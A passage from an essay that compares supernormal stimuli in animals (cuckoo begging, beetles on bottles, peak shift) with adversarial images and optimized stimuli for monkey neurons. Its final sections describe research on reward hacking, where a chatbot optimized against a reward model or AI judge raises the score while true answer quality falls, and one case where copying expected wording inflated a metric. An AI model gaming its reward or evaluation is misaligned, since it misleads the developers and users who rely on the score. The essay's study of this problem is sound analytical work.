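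The arithmetic explains how small changes can add up but not why networks learn weights that allow this. Buckner recounts that researchers first blamed the nonlinear parts of networks, then decided that the networks were too linear far from their training examples. The second explanation resembles the overlap model of peak shift. In both, the detector extends a trend that was correct for familiar stimuli to stimuli on which it has not been tested.

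A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues challenged many researchers' belief that the weights reflected accidental quirks of the training photographs. As Buckner describes it, networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary photographs well. When the researchers instead removed from the training images the features that people can't recognize, networks became harder to fool but less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that these features are real and useful for prediction. Other groups, including some initial sceptics, repeated and extended the results.

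Ilyas and colleagues' account is the one most like peak shift. Hanson's pigeons learned a real difference between two colours and then responded most to a colour that exaggerated it. They propose that a network also learns real differences between categories, and that an adversarial change exaggerates them. Unlike the colour difference Hanson chose, these differences may be invisible to people. A pattern that looks unfamiliar to us would then be an exaggeration of something in ordinary photographs.

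Buckner warns that a feature can be useful without being part of the object. Lens flare in a photograph is a good clue to a bright light nearby, but the camera's lens produced it. Some of the features networks use may similarly be artifacts of how networks process images. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of such artifacts before they can tell whether this is the case.

The peak-shift and artifact explanations lead to different predictions. If adversarial patterns come from exaggerating a learned difference, then training the same kind of network to tell dogs from wolves instead of dogs from cats should change which patterns make it classify an image as a dog. If they come from the network's construction, much of the pattern should stay the same. Adversarial examples often work on several networks with different designs. Useful learned features explain this better than artifacts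 do, but those designs may share the parts that cause the artifacts.

Gorton and Lewis propose a third explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Each feature is a direction in the space of the units' activity. When there are more features than units, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Normally only a few features are active at once, and this interference has little effect. But if a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, and an attacker raises each of those by 0.05, each adds only 0.005 to the target, but together they add 0.25.

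To test this, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then recover them. When each feature was present less often, the networks packed in more features. Adversarial changes then generally did more damage, except when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. These experiments are good evidence that superposition can cause the weakness in small networks.

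The evidence from a real image-recognition network, ResNet18, is weaker. Nobody can measure or control its superposition directly, so Gorton and Lewis tested how well a second network could rebuild its activity from a few features at a time. The second network did better with versions of ResNet18 trained on adversarial examples, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign that those versions have less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but if those versions ignore fine detail, their activity may vary in fewer ways, which would also make it easier to rebuild.

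Superposition and peak shift both depend on overlap between stimuli or features that the detector should keep apart. But peak shift pushes the best stimulus away from a particular alternative, so the result still has more of what made the original distinctive, while superposition can produce a strong response to a mixture of features unrelated to the target. The orange and blue "starfish" looks more like a result of peak shift, and the static that the digit network classified as digits looks more like a result of superposition.

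## From a neuron's response to perception and behaviour

When a chick pecks at a striped rod, the whole animal is responding, whereas a neuron's response to an optimized image shows only that one cell, or a few neighbouring cells, fired more. The monkey may not see anything special in the image or behave any differently. People mostly saw no face in the images that excited monkeys' face neurons, though monkeys might see one.

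### The missing premise

Suppose an optimized image makes a face neuron fire more than any photograph does, and this neuron helps the monkey recognize faces. We can conclude that the monkey will respond to the image as an exaggerated face only if the readout, which turns the firing of many neurons into a percept or an action, tracks that neuron's firing.

For example, take a readout that averages 100 neurons, each of which fires at 50 spikes per second when the monkey sees a face. An optimized image drives one neuron to 100 spikes per second and leaves the other 99 at 10. The average is then

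(1 × 100 + 99 × 10) / 100 = 10.9

The chosen neuron's face signal has doubled, but the readout, which averages all the neurons, has dropped from 50 to 10.9. Even if the other neurons had kept firing at 50, the average would have risen only to 50.5.

The image would raise this readout above 50 if it drove at least 45 of the neurons to 100, or if the readout gave the chosen neuron more than 44% of the total weight. A readout that took the highest firing rate would double. So the effect on the animal depends on how the image affects other neurons and how the brain combines their responses, and a recording from one neuron shows neither.

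One neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated objects, as Wang and Ponce point out, so the brain could not tell those objects apart from that neuron's response alone. But neighbouring neurons often prefer similar features, so an image that excites one may well excite many others.

### Do monkeys' choices follow these neurons?

Monkeys' choices vary with the firing of individual neurons in the inferotemporal cortex. In *Modulation of neural responses in inferotemporal cortex during the interpretation of ambiguous photographs* (2008), Liu and Jagadeesh trained monkeys to classify blends of two photographs as one or the other. They rewarded choices at random for one ambiguous blend, so there was no correct answer to learn. The monkeys interpreted this blend differently in different sessions, and their interpretation was highly correlated with how individual neurons responded to it. However,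 the neural responses may not have caused the choices, since a monkey's expectations could have affected both.

Stimulating neurons directly is a better test of causation. In *Relationship Between the Activities of Gloss-Selective Neurons in the Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex and the Gloss Discrimination Behavior of the Monkey*, weak electric currents made a monkey more likely to choose a test object as glossier than a reference object. But the most effective stimulation sites tended to be slightly in front of where the researchers had recorded gloss-selective neurons. The neurons that respond to a feature may therefore not be the ones that most influence choices about it.

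Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, stimulated neurons with light instead of current. They made neurons in two monkeys sensitive to light and implanted small lamps over these neurons. On each trial, the monkey watched a picture that changed briefly and then changed back. On half of the trials, a lamp also activated about a cubic millimetre of cortex during the change. The monkey earned a reward for correctly reporting whether a lamp had activated the cortex.

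When Shahbazi and colleagues first introduced the picture changes, the monkeys often mistook them for stimulation. False alarms rose from 8% to 39% of trials in one monkey and from 5% to 38% in the other. Within a day, the monkeys learned to tell the two apart. The researchers then searched for picture changes that would still fool them, keeping and altering the ones that caused the most false alarms. Random changes caused false alarms on about 3% to 6% of trials, while the most effective images from the search caused them on more than 60%. A second search under the same conditions in each monkey led to similar images, so the first result was not just chance.

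This is good evidence that activating a small part of the inferotemporal cortex changes what a monkey sees in a specific way that a picture can imitate. The search resembles the ethologists' experiments more than searches on neurons do, because it selects images by what the animal does. But a cubic millimetre contains many neurons, and the equipment couldn't record their firing, so we don't know whether the winning images excited the neurons that were stimulated.

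The effect of stimulation also depends on what the monkey is looking at. Earlier work by the same laboratory found that monkeys were worst at detecting stimulation while looking at a blank screen. Azadi, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Behavioral detectability of electrical stimulation of inferior temporal neurons* that monkeys detect stimulation more easily when looking at a picture that the stimulated neurons respond to strongly. It seems likely that the brain interprets the neurons' extra firing together with everything else the picture evokes, because a readout that simply followed those neurons wouldn't obviously produce these results.

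*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the missing premise. The researchers recorded responses to 4,000 generated pictures, then made sequences of seven pictures intended to change the response of one recording site while leaving the others unchanged. A monkey saw a picture from a sequence and had to match it to the first or last picture. On some trials, the researchers also passed a current through the chosen site. If the readout follows that site, the current should push the monkey's choices in the same direction as pictures that excite the site.

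In the first experiment, with two monkeys, the current had no significant overall effect, but sites where a network model predicted a bigger shift tended to show one, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.53. In a second experiment, with one monkey, the choices shifted significantly in the intended direction (p = 0.043), by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but the model no longer predicted which sites would work best (r = 0.09). Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge that failing electrodes limited the tests and that they didn't compare their chosen sites and pictures with random ones. The results modestly support the premise for a small patch of neurons, but provide little evidence about driving one neuron to an extreme.

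### Neurons that respond to barely visible changes

Recordings from monkeys show how far a neuron's firing can change while a picture looks almost the same. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* *neural representations*, measured the size of a change as

ε = √(sum of squared changes to the colour values)

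where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, ε = 10 is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 7 steps out of 255. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives 1.73.

Over six days, Guo and colleagues showed photographs and altered versions to a monkey that only had to keep its gaze steady. After each session, they retrained a network model on the responses and used it to design better changes. They then altered photographs from categories that a site responded to weakly, such as dogs, to raise its firing. On average, a change of about ε = 4 was enough to match the site's response to its preferred categories. At ε = 10, the altered photographs drew an average of 310 spikes per second across 17 sites, compared with 216 for the preferred categories.

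Guo and colleagues call these pictures "super-stimuli", but 216 is the average response to photographs from the preferred categories. Some of those photographs must have drawn a stronger response, so the 44% lead doesn't show that the altered pictures exceeded the natural maximum. The altered pictures do show that a site's preference for a category can disappear after a small change to the picture. Most of them didn't look like members of the site's preferred categories.

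The study's only behavioural test was on people. Fifty participants saw two pictures in quick succession and judged whether they were identical. For changes of ε = 1, they were right 51% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This confirms that the smallest changes were nearly invisible, but the changes that produced 310 spikes per second were ten times as large. Participants were also not asked what they saw in the pictures.

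Guo and colleagues describe a paradox: primates seem to recognize objects reliably even though the neurons involved are easy to disturb. Recognition may be less reliable than it seems, and nobody had looked for the image changes that disrupt it. Alternatively, the brain may correct errors by combining the responses of many neurons, as the averaging readout does when only one of its inputs changes.

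Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, showed that it is possible to raise one site's firing while leaving others almost unaffected. They recorded from small groups of inferotemporal sites in three monkeys, fitted a network model overnight, and tested altered photographs the next day. In one group of seven sites, they targeted three in turn, using 50 photographs:

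| Target | Strongest response to an unaltered photograph (spikes per second) | Average response to altered photographs (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 294 | 514 |
| Site 2 | 223 | 252 |
| Site 3 | 164 | 152 |

The average increases were 3.5 to 5.4 times the standard deviation of a site's normal responses, while responses at untargeted sites usually changed little. In a wider set of tests, which often targeted several sites at once, the intended change was about 2.5 times as large as the unintended one.

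The altered photographs looked nearly the same as the originals to the researchers. The researchers suggest that many patterns of inferotemporal activity may correspond to the same percept, in which case a neuron could fire far above its usual range without the monkey seeing a difference. But they measured only firing during steady fixation and leave tests of perception to future work. They also recorded from about ten sites in an area with roughly ten million neurons, so a readout of the whole area might have changed in ways they couldn't detect.

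### Changing what people report

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tested altered images on neurons in monkeys and on behaviour in people. They recorded from face-selective areas in two monkeys that only had to look at the screen, and asked people to categorize the same pictures. One aim was to make altered photographs of human faces pass for monkey faces.

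The researchers fitted a network model to 22 face neurons in one monkey and used it in two ways. With the single-neuron method, they altered a picture to raise the predicted firing of one neuron, which they chose because its optimized image had monkey-like features. With the pattern method, they tried to reproduce how all 22 neurons fire in response to monkey faces. In the averaging example, this would mean making every neuron respond as it would to a face, instead of driving one of them to 100.

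People classified 64% of the best pattern images as monkeys at the largest change tested, equivalent to about 28 steps out of 255 per colour value. All versions of both methods succeeded between 46% and 65% of the time, so the single-neuron images also changed many people's answers. Untargeted changes, such as blurring or scrambling, succeeded at most 14% of the time. The single-neuron result may not support the missing premise, because the researchers had picked a neuron whose optimized image already looked monkey-like. Changes that excite such a neuron may add monkey features that many other neurons also respond to.

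The effect on the monkeys' neurons was weaker. A classifier trained on their responses to unaltered faces labelled only 19% of the pattern images as monkeys. The best result, 21%, came from blending each face with a version that another network had translated into a monkey face. Turning noise into a face was much easier. Blending in a photograph of a face worked on people 94% of the time, and a similar method worked on the classifier 91% of the time. This is unsurprising, since the blended images do contain a faint face.

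Images that fooled the classifier more also tended to fool people more, with correlations above 0.24 for individual images in each of the three tasks. So monkeys' neuronal responses partly predict people's choices. But the researchers built the classifier that decodes those responses, and the monkeys made no choices that could show whether their brains decode them in a similar way.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested the first of Guo and colleagues' explanations, that recognition is less reliable than it seems. They used a network trained on adversarial examples to design changes to photographs. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. At ε = 30, or about 20 steps out of 255 per colour value, roughly 90% of answers no longer matched the original photograph.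 When the changes were designed to suggest a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

Changes designed with an ordinary network had no such targeted effect, and neither did blending in a photograph from the target category. The changes that did work therefore depended on their content and not just their size. But the search raised the network's score for a whole category, which is calculated from many units, rather than the response of one neuron, and nobody recorded any neurons firing. A dog-like picture that people call a dog 60% of the time is also not a supernormal dog, because a real photograph of a dog should do at least as well.

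Evidence is mixed on whether image changes designed for ordinary networks also influence people. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that subtle changes do, while Yuan and colleagues found them generally ineffective. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often anticipate how a network will label an adversarial image, even one resembling television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this, finding that agreement between people and networks was weak and dropped to near chance under stricter controls. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour and on the few answers available, so someone may pick "crab" for an orange pattern without seeing a crab.

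The studies of altered images differ in whose responses they measured:

| Study | Neurons recorded | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | One monkey, during passive viewing | People detecting a change |
| Gaziv and colleagues (2025) | Three monkeys, during passive viewing | None |
| Yuan and colleagues | Two monkeys, during passive viewing | People choosing between two categories |
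| Gaziv and colleagues (2023) | None | People choosing among nine categories |
| Shahbazi and colleagues | None | Monkeys reporting stimulation |

None of them recorded an animal's neurons and measured that animal's choices about the same altered images.

### What monkeys look at

Monkeys look at what interests them without training, so gaze is a natural way to test whether an optimized image is attractive. Rose, Johnson and colleagues came close to such a test in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity and gaze behavior* (2021). They made optimized images for sites across the visual cortex of two monkeys, then let the same monkeys look freely at 5,223 photographs for a second each. From each photograph, they cut out the patch that the monkey looked at first.

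They compared these patches with the optimized images, using activity in a late layer of AlexNet to measure similarity. For comparison, they took patches from the same screen positions in other photographs. They also made shuffled images by rearranging the numbers in each optimized image's code before the generator turned it into a picture. The results for one monkey were:

| | Patches it looked at | Other patches |
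|---|---|---|
| Optimized images | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled images | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Rose and colleagues emphasize that the optimized images were most similar to the patches the monkey had looked at. But the optimized and shuffled images were both more similar to those patches than to the others, by the same 0.05. In the other monkey, the gap was also the same for both kinds of image. So the gap may reflect how generated images differ from dull backgrounds such as walls and ground, rather than anything the neurons contributed.

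The content of the images is better evidence for a link with gaze. A second network was more likely to label the optimized images as animals than the shuffled ones, and the patches the monkeys looked at than the other patches. Monkeys seem to look at the kinds of things that their visual neurons respond to. Rose and colleagues didn't include the optimized images in the free-viewing test, so we don't know from this work whether an optimized image would hold a monkey's gaze longer than a photograph of another monkey would.

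There seems to be no published test of whether animals prefer, approach or look longer at images optimized for their own neurons. Evidence on people's preferences is also missing. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* checked its models against existing ratings of how pleasant and exciting photographs were, but collected no ratings of the images it synthesized. Evans's theory that people enjoy art because it strongly stimulates their visual systems predicts that they would like optimized images.

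In a direct test, researchers could show a monkey an optimized image beside the photographs that excite the same neuron most, and record both the neuron and the monkey's gaze. A monkey may look longer at any strange picture, so images optimized for other neurons, which look just as strange, would be a good control. If the monkey looked longest at the image made for the recorded neuron, and the same happened with other neurons, this would be evidence that its behaviour tracks these neurons' responses.

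## When a strong response counts as exploiting a proxy

If a monkey did look longest at an image optimized for one of its own neurons, we still couldn't conclude that the image had fooled it. The monkey might just like looking at it, and looking does it no harm. To say that a stimulus exploits a detector's proxy is to claim much more than a strong response. The claim has five conditions:

1. A detector responds to some cue.
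2. The cue tracked a target in the setting where evolution, learning or training formed the detector.
3. Something relies on the response as a sign of the target.
4. A new stimulus raises the cue without a matching rise in the target.
5. Someone bears a cost as a result.

This list doesn't include exceeding the natural maximum. A stimulus can exploit a proxy without being supernormal, just as a forged banknote can fool a shopkeeper without looking more like money than a real one does. A supernormal stimulus can also do almost no exploiting. The striped rod drew more pecks than a model head, but each of Ross-Smith's chicks lost very little by pecking at it because they spent only 30 seconds with it.

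### The cuckoo's begging

A female common cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of another species. Soon after hatching, the young cuckoo throws out the hosts' eggs or chicks, and the hosts feed it for weeks. A pair of reed warblers, which are much smaller than the cuckoo, bring this one chick about as much food as they would a brood of four.

A cuckoo chick's rapid calls, not its size alone, explain how much reed warblers feed it. When Nick Davies and colleagues replaced a reed warbler brood with a single blackbird or song thrush chick of similar size to a cuckoo, the parents fed it at about the rate for one warbler chick. When the researchers also played cuckoo calls beside the blackbird or thrush, the parents fed it as if it were a cuckoo. One reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times per second and a whole brood about 3.6 times, while a lone cuckoo calls 5.6 times.

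Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication*, found that reed warbler parents combine two cues, the sight of open mouths and the sound of calls. Together, these indicate the chicks' need more accurately than either does alone. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth to show, where a brood has several, and it compensates with exaggerated calls. This is much like Tinbergen's heterogeneous summation, in which a strong cue makes up for a weak one.

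The cuckoo chick meets all five conditions. The host parents rely on mouths and calls as signs of hungry offspring, and the cuckoo supplies the calls without being their offspring. But it isn't clearly a supernormal stimulus. If the natural stimulus is a whole brood, the cuckoo calls at a higher rate but doesn't receive more care. The hosts' own young are already dead when the begging starts, so the harm from the begging is weeks of wasted work and perhaps the loss of a chance to nest again that season.

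A cuckoo chick's bright red mouth is striking, but the colour does not appear to make hosts feed the chick more. Biologists had often assumed that it was a supernormal stimulus. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) tested this in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo* by reddening the mouths of the hosts' own nestlings. Robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave the red-mouthed nestlings no more food than the others.

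Cuckoo chicks' begging calls don't make every host feed its young more. For *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) played recordings for an hour at a time beside barn swallow nests in north-eastern China, where cuckoos only occasionally use swallows as hosts. Males made fewer feeding visits during cuckoo calls than during silence or the calls of other swallow chicks, although the researchers had expected cuckoo calls to increase feeding by the parents. Females also made fewer visits when the calls came from cuckoos that had grown up in reed warbler nests.

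The cuckoo recordings were 3.5 to 6.3 decibels quieter than the swallow recordings, which weakens the comparison between them. The lower volume can't explain why males fed their chicks less during the cuckoo recordings than in silence. However, the silent hour always came first, so some of the drop may reflect disturbance that built up over the tests. Either way, the experiment doesn't support the idea that cuckoo calls attract extra care from every bird that hears them.

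### Beetles on bottles

Some objects lure animals even though nobody made them to do so. The biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz published an example in 1983. They were looking for insects beside a road in Western Australia when they saw a male jewel beetle trying to mate with an empty beer bottle. According to KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), they then set out four such bottles on open ground. Within 30 minutes, two of the bottles had attracted beetles, and six males mounted them in total. The males stayed until the researchers removed them, and one held on even while ants bit his genitals.

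Female jewel beetles are large, golden brown and covered in small dimples. The bottles were larger and similar in colour, with rows of small bumps near the base. Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize WINNER* adds that wine bottles of a different brown drew no beetles, so the males weren't simply attracted to glass. The comparison doesn't show which feature mattered, because the wine bottles differed in shape as well as colour.

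The bottles meet the five conditions. A male relies on colour and texture to find a female, a bottle has both without being a female, and a male attracted to one loses time and sometimes his life. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the bottles acted as supernormal releasers, but they didn't give males a choice between a bottle and a live female. Their observation of six males on four bottles therefore shows that bottles attract males, but doesn't show that males prefer them to females.

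Natural selection can improve a cuckoo's begging because cuckoos that beg more effectively tend to leave more descendants. Attracting beetles doesn't benefit a bottle or make later bottles more attractive. KUNC describes a similar accident in the American Midwest, where hummingbirds mistook red insulators on electric fences for flowers and died when they touched the wire. The manufacturer stopped using red, which removed the cue but didn't change the birds' preference. KUNC also says that brewers removed the bumps from their bottles to protect the beetles, but gives no source.

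### Signals that use an older preference

Courtship signals can also take advantage of responses that evolved for something else. Biologists call this sensory exploitation, or a sensory trap when the signal imitates something the receiver encounters outside courtship, such as food or shelter. Despite the name, the receiver doesn't always lose out.

Males of the fiddler crab *Uca beebei* sometimes build a mud pillar beside their burrows. A female looking for a mate has to cross open ground, where predators can catch her. Crabs in the open tend to run towards upright objects and hide behind them, and the biologist John Christy proposed that this habit draws females to the pillars.

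The female runs to a pillar because of a response that evolved when upright objects offered shelter, and a pillar does offer some. It may also give her more time to assess the male, since she doesn't have to watch so carefully for predators. The male benefits from a response that didn't evolve for choosing mates, but the pillar may provide enough shelter that the female loses nothing. To find out, we would have to compare the survival and offspring of females that respond to pillars with those of females that don't.

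Water mites are closer to the cuckoo example. Females hunt by responding to vibrations from prey, and courting males produce similar vibrations, so the female responds as if to prey. Even so, she may gain from finding a mate sooner, and this could outweigh the wasted attack. Studies of sensory exploitation usually set out to show that a signal uses an older preference, which requires evidence about which came first. Showing that the signal exploits the receiver requires evidence about what the receiver loses by responding.

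### A neuron with nothing at stake

The monkey neuron whose optimized images showed a brown and pink shape clearly meets the first condition, because it still responded strongly to those images when Ponce and colleagues retested it.

The case for a target is much weaker. Only half of the natural images that most excited the neuron showed a monkey, so "monkey" loosely describes what its firing indicated, and nobody has found a better description. The case is stronger for the face neurons that Bardon and colleagues studied, because their firing rose with how face-like people found a natural image.

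We also don't know whether anything depended on this one neuron's firing, since the monkey had no decision to make about the pictures. Without knowing the target, we can't tell whether the optimized images lacked it. Nobody measured whether the strong response put the monkey at a disadvantage, and it is hard to see how it could have, since the monkey's task was the same for every picture.

An experimenter could test the remaining conditions together by giving a monkey food for touching whichever of two pictures shows a face. If an image optimized for its face neurons regularly led it to touch the wrong picture, the monkey would have relied on a misleading response and lost food as a result. Until someone runs this experiment, the claim that such images exploit a proxy in these neurons is a guess.

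### Responses that nothing has tested

Someone could object that a strong response to a stimulus that doesn't exist in nature isn't a defect, just as we don't call a bathroom scale faulty for misreading a weight far above its limit. Selection shaped animals' responses to the stimuli they met, and training shaped networks' responses to the photographs in the training set. On this view, there is no correct response to other stimuli.

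We can make the objection precise. Let p(x) be the probability of meeting stimulus x, and c(x) the cost of the detector's response to it. The expected cost is the sum over all stimuli:

expected cost = Σ p(x) c(x)

If p(x) is zero, c(x) doesn't affect the total, however large it is. Before there were beer bottles, a male jewel beetle lost nothing by mounting anything large, brown and bumpy, because in practice only females fitted that description.

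The objection is right about that earlier world, but p(x) can change. Bottles changed it by accident, whereas a sender or an optimizer shifts it towards stimuli that produce the response the sender benefits from or the optimizer maximizes. Suppose a detector makes a harmful mistake on one stimulus in a million. An animal that meets stimuli at random will hardly ever come to harm from it. But a search guided by the detector's responses may find that stimulus quickly and then produce it every time, so the same mistake does harm repeatedly even though the detector hasn't changed.

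Whether a response is a defect depends on a stated set of stimuli, just as whether a stimulus is supernormal depends on a stated set of natural ones. The objection that an animal doesn't normally encounter such stimuli mostly holds for the monkey neuron, since no one shows optimized images to monkeys outside the laboratory, but it fails for a reed warbler in a marsh where cuckoos are common.

### Receivers that fight back

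When an exploited response begins to reduce an animal's fitness, selection can weaken it. In *Parasites and supernormal manipulation* (2001), Holen and colleagues used game theory to work out how far a parasite such as a cuckoo can exaggerate its begging before this happens. They found that the limit depends on how common parasites are. If parasites exaggerate beyond it, hosts that treat exaggerated begging as a sign of a parasite do better than hosts that feed every chick.

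A rough calculation shows why. Suppose hosts refuse to feed any nest whose begging is above some cut-off. Let q be the share of nests with a parasite, s the benefit of abandoning one, b the value of a healthy brood, and e the share of healthy broods that the hosts abandon by mistake. Refusing pays if

q·s > (1 − q)·e·b

Suppose a healthy brood is worth 1 and abandoning a cuckoo early is worth 0.25, because the pair might nest again. All the numbers in this example are invented, but a parasite in one nest in six is close to the rate Tian and colleagues report for Oriental reed warblers near the swallows they studied.

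| Nests with a parasite | Healthy broods abandoned by mistake | Benefit per nest | Loss per nest | Does refusing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 2% | 0.013 | 0.019 | No |
| 1 in 6 | 2% | 0.042 | 0.017 | Yes |
| 1 in 20 | 0.5% | 0.013 | 0.005 | Yes |

The last row shows what happens if parasites beg even more intensely. Hosts can then raise the cut-off, make fewer mistakes with their own young, and still catch the parasites. Exaggeration brings in more food but also makes the parasite easier to identify, so it works best where parasites are rare. Rarity also protects parasites because hosts that seldom meet them gain little from evolving a defence.

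Some hosts do reject cuckoo chicks, including Australia's superb fairy-wrens, which host two species of bronze-cuckoo. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner, in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection*, found that the wrens never deserted their own broods but abandoned 40% of nests with a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick. They abandoned every nest with a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which uses fairy-wrens as hosts only occasionally. *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010) concludes that cuckoo chicks evolved to mimic the hosts' chicks in response to this rejection.

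Rejection by the hosts favoured chicks that looked more like the hosts' own, rather than chicks that exaggerated those features. We would expect the opposite from a search against a passive detector. A supernormal signal may therefore be a sign that the receiver hasn't yet developed a defence, or has little reason to.

Receivers can also affect signals by learning within their own lifetimes. Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) asked whether exaggerated signals that burden the sender might evolve because receivers learn them faster. They argue that faster learning can't drive exaggeration unless the senders are related or the same sender and receiver meet repeatedly. The likely reason is that a sender's effort to teach a receiver would otherwise mostly benefit its rivals. They propose instead that biases in recognition cause exaggeration, and support this with simulations in which senders and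 neural-network receivers evolve together.

An image-recognition network with fixed weights can't adapt when it is exploited, because losses to its users don't change its responses. A search for images that exploit it can therefore keep every gain it makes. This resembles the simulation by Enquist and colleagues in which actors became better at exploiting reactors that could no longer evolve. People can retrain a network, but they first have to notice the problem and collect examples of it. Even after retraining, the digit network that Nguyen and colleagues tested still misclassified new patterns as digits.

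### A score that keeps rising

Machine learning has a well-measured case that meets all five conditions. Chatbot developers often want their chatbot to give answers that people prefer, but asking people about every answer would be too slow. So they ask people to compare a limited number of pairs of answers, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

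The reward model responds to features of the text that tracked people's preferences in the training comparisons. The developers rely on its score, but the chatbot may find answers that raise the score without being better. Users then get worse answers than the developers would expect from the score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops. Reliable human judgments would have required a huge number of labels, so they used a "gold" reward model instead of people to supply the comparisons for training a proxy reward model. They then optimized answers against the proxy and tracked both models' scores. Their simplest method, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

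To measure how hard the search has pushed, they used the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from that of ordinary answers. For best-of-n sampling, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gain in the gold score roughly follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the gains disappear. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the search reaches the peak gain of 1.0 by choosing from about 147 answers. Choosing from 8,192 answers gives a higher proxy score but a gain of only 0.83. For reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot itself, Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different curve that also rises and then falls.

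More training data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights). The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

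Their explanation is a relative of the rule that the natural maximum grows with the number of photographs. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different answers. Even someone who learned the exact quality of all of them could do no better than pick the best one. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and every answer is relevant to the question at hand, the expected gain is at most

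σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M))

A search can push further than this, but the data can't tell it which of the remaining answers are good.

The same rise and fall occurs when another language model does the scoring. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using GPT-4o mini to score the answers against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, they also gave the models questions from a different test and had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers.

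On the medical test, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On the science test, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Strictness alone would lower a judge's scores throughout training, but it wouldn't make them fall over time. The stronger judge could still make mistakes that depend on the style of the answers, so its score is only the best available estimate of quality.

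Yang and colleagues then made the detector less predictable by randomly leaving out some criteria at each step. Leaving out about half of them reduced the decline on the science test from 21.5 points to 16.4. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback also slows the decline, though each round helps less. These measures resemble the defenses a host evolves against a parasite, except that developers have to carry them out.

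### What the animal cases add

The usual statistical explanation treats the proxy score as the target plus an independent error. If both follow bell curves with the same spread, an answer that scores 2 above average on the proxy has an expected quality 1 above average, and an answer that scores 4 above has an expected quality 2 above. Half of the apparent improvement is error, but expected quality still rises with the score.

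An imperfect proxy is not enough to cause a decline in true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so choosing the highest does no harm. Whether optimization does harm depends on how the errors relate to the answers it favours. The paper also describes a change to a model's instructions that raised one measure of its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected wording. The model became no more precise at finding defects, so the score became misleading even though the quality it stood for did not fall.

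The animal cases suggest where such errors may lie. Staddon's argument about one-sided penalties predicts that a preference will continue in any direction where the detector has not been exposed to bad examples. If people comparing answers saw many that were too short but few that were too long, a reward model might keep rewarding length well after readers lose patience. We could test this by changing the mix of answers in the training comparisons. To find which cue drives the response, researchers can add length, headings or a confident tone to an answer one at a time, as Ross-Smith did with the rod's features on a model head. The cuckoo and fairy-wren cases also raise the question of whether the receiver can change, which a curve for a fixed reward model leaves out.

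Ethologists compared responses to a small number of models, and they had no equivalent of the KL divergence used in the statistical work to measure how far each model was from ordinary stimuli. They also rarely measured the target alongside the response. For example, we know how many times chicks pecked at rods of different thicknesses, but not how much food a chick would have lost by preferring each one.
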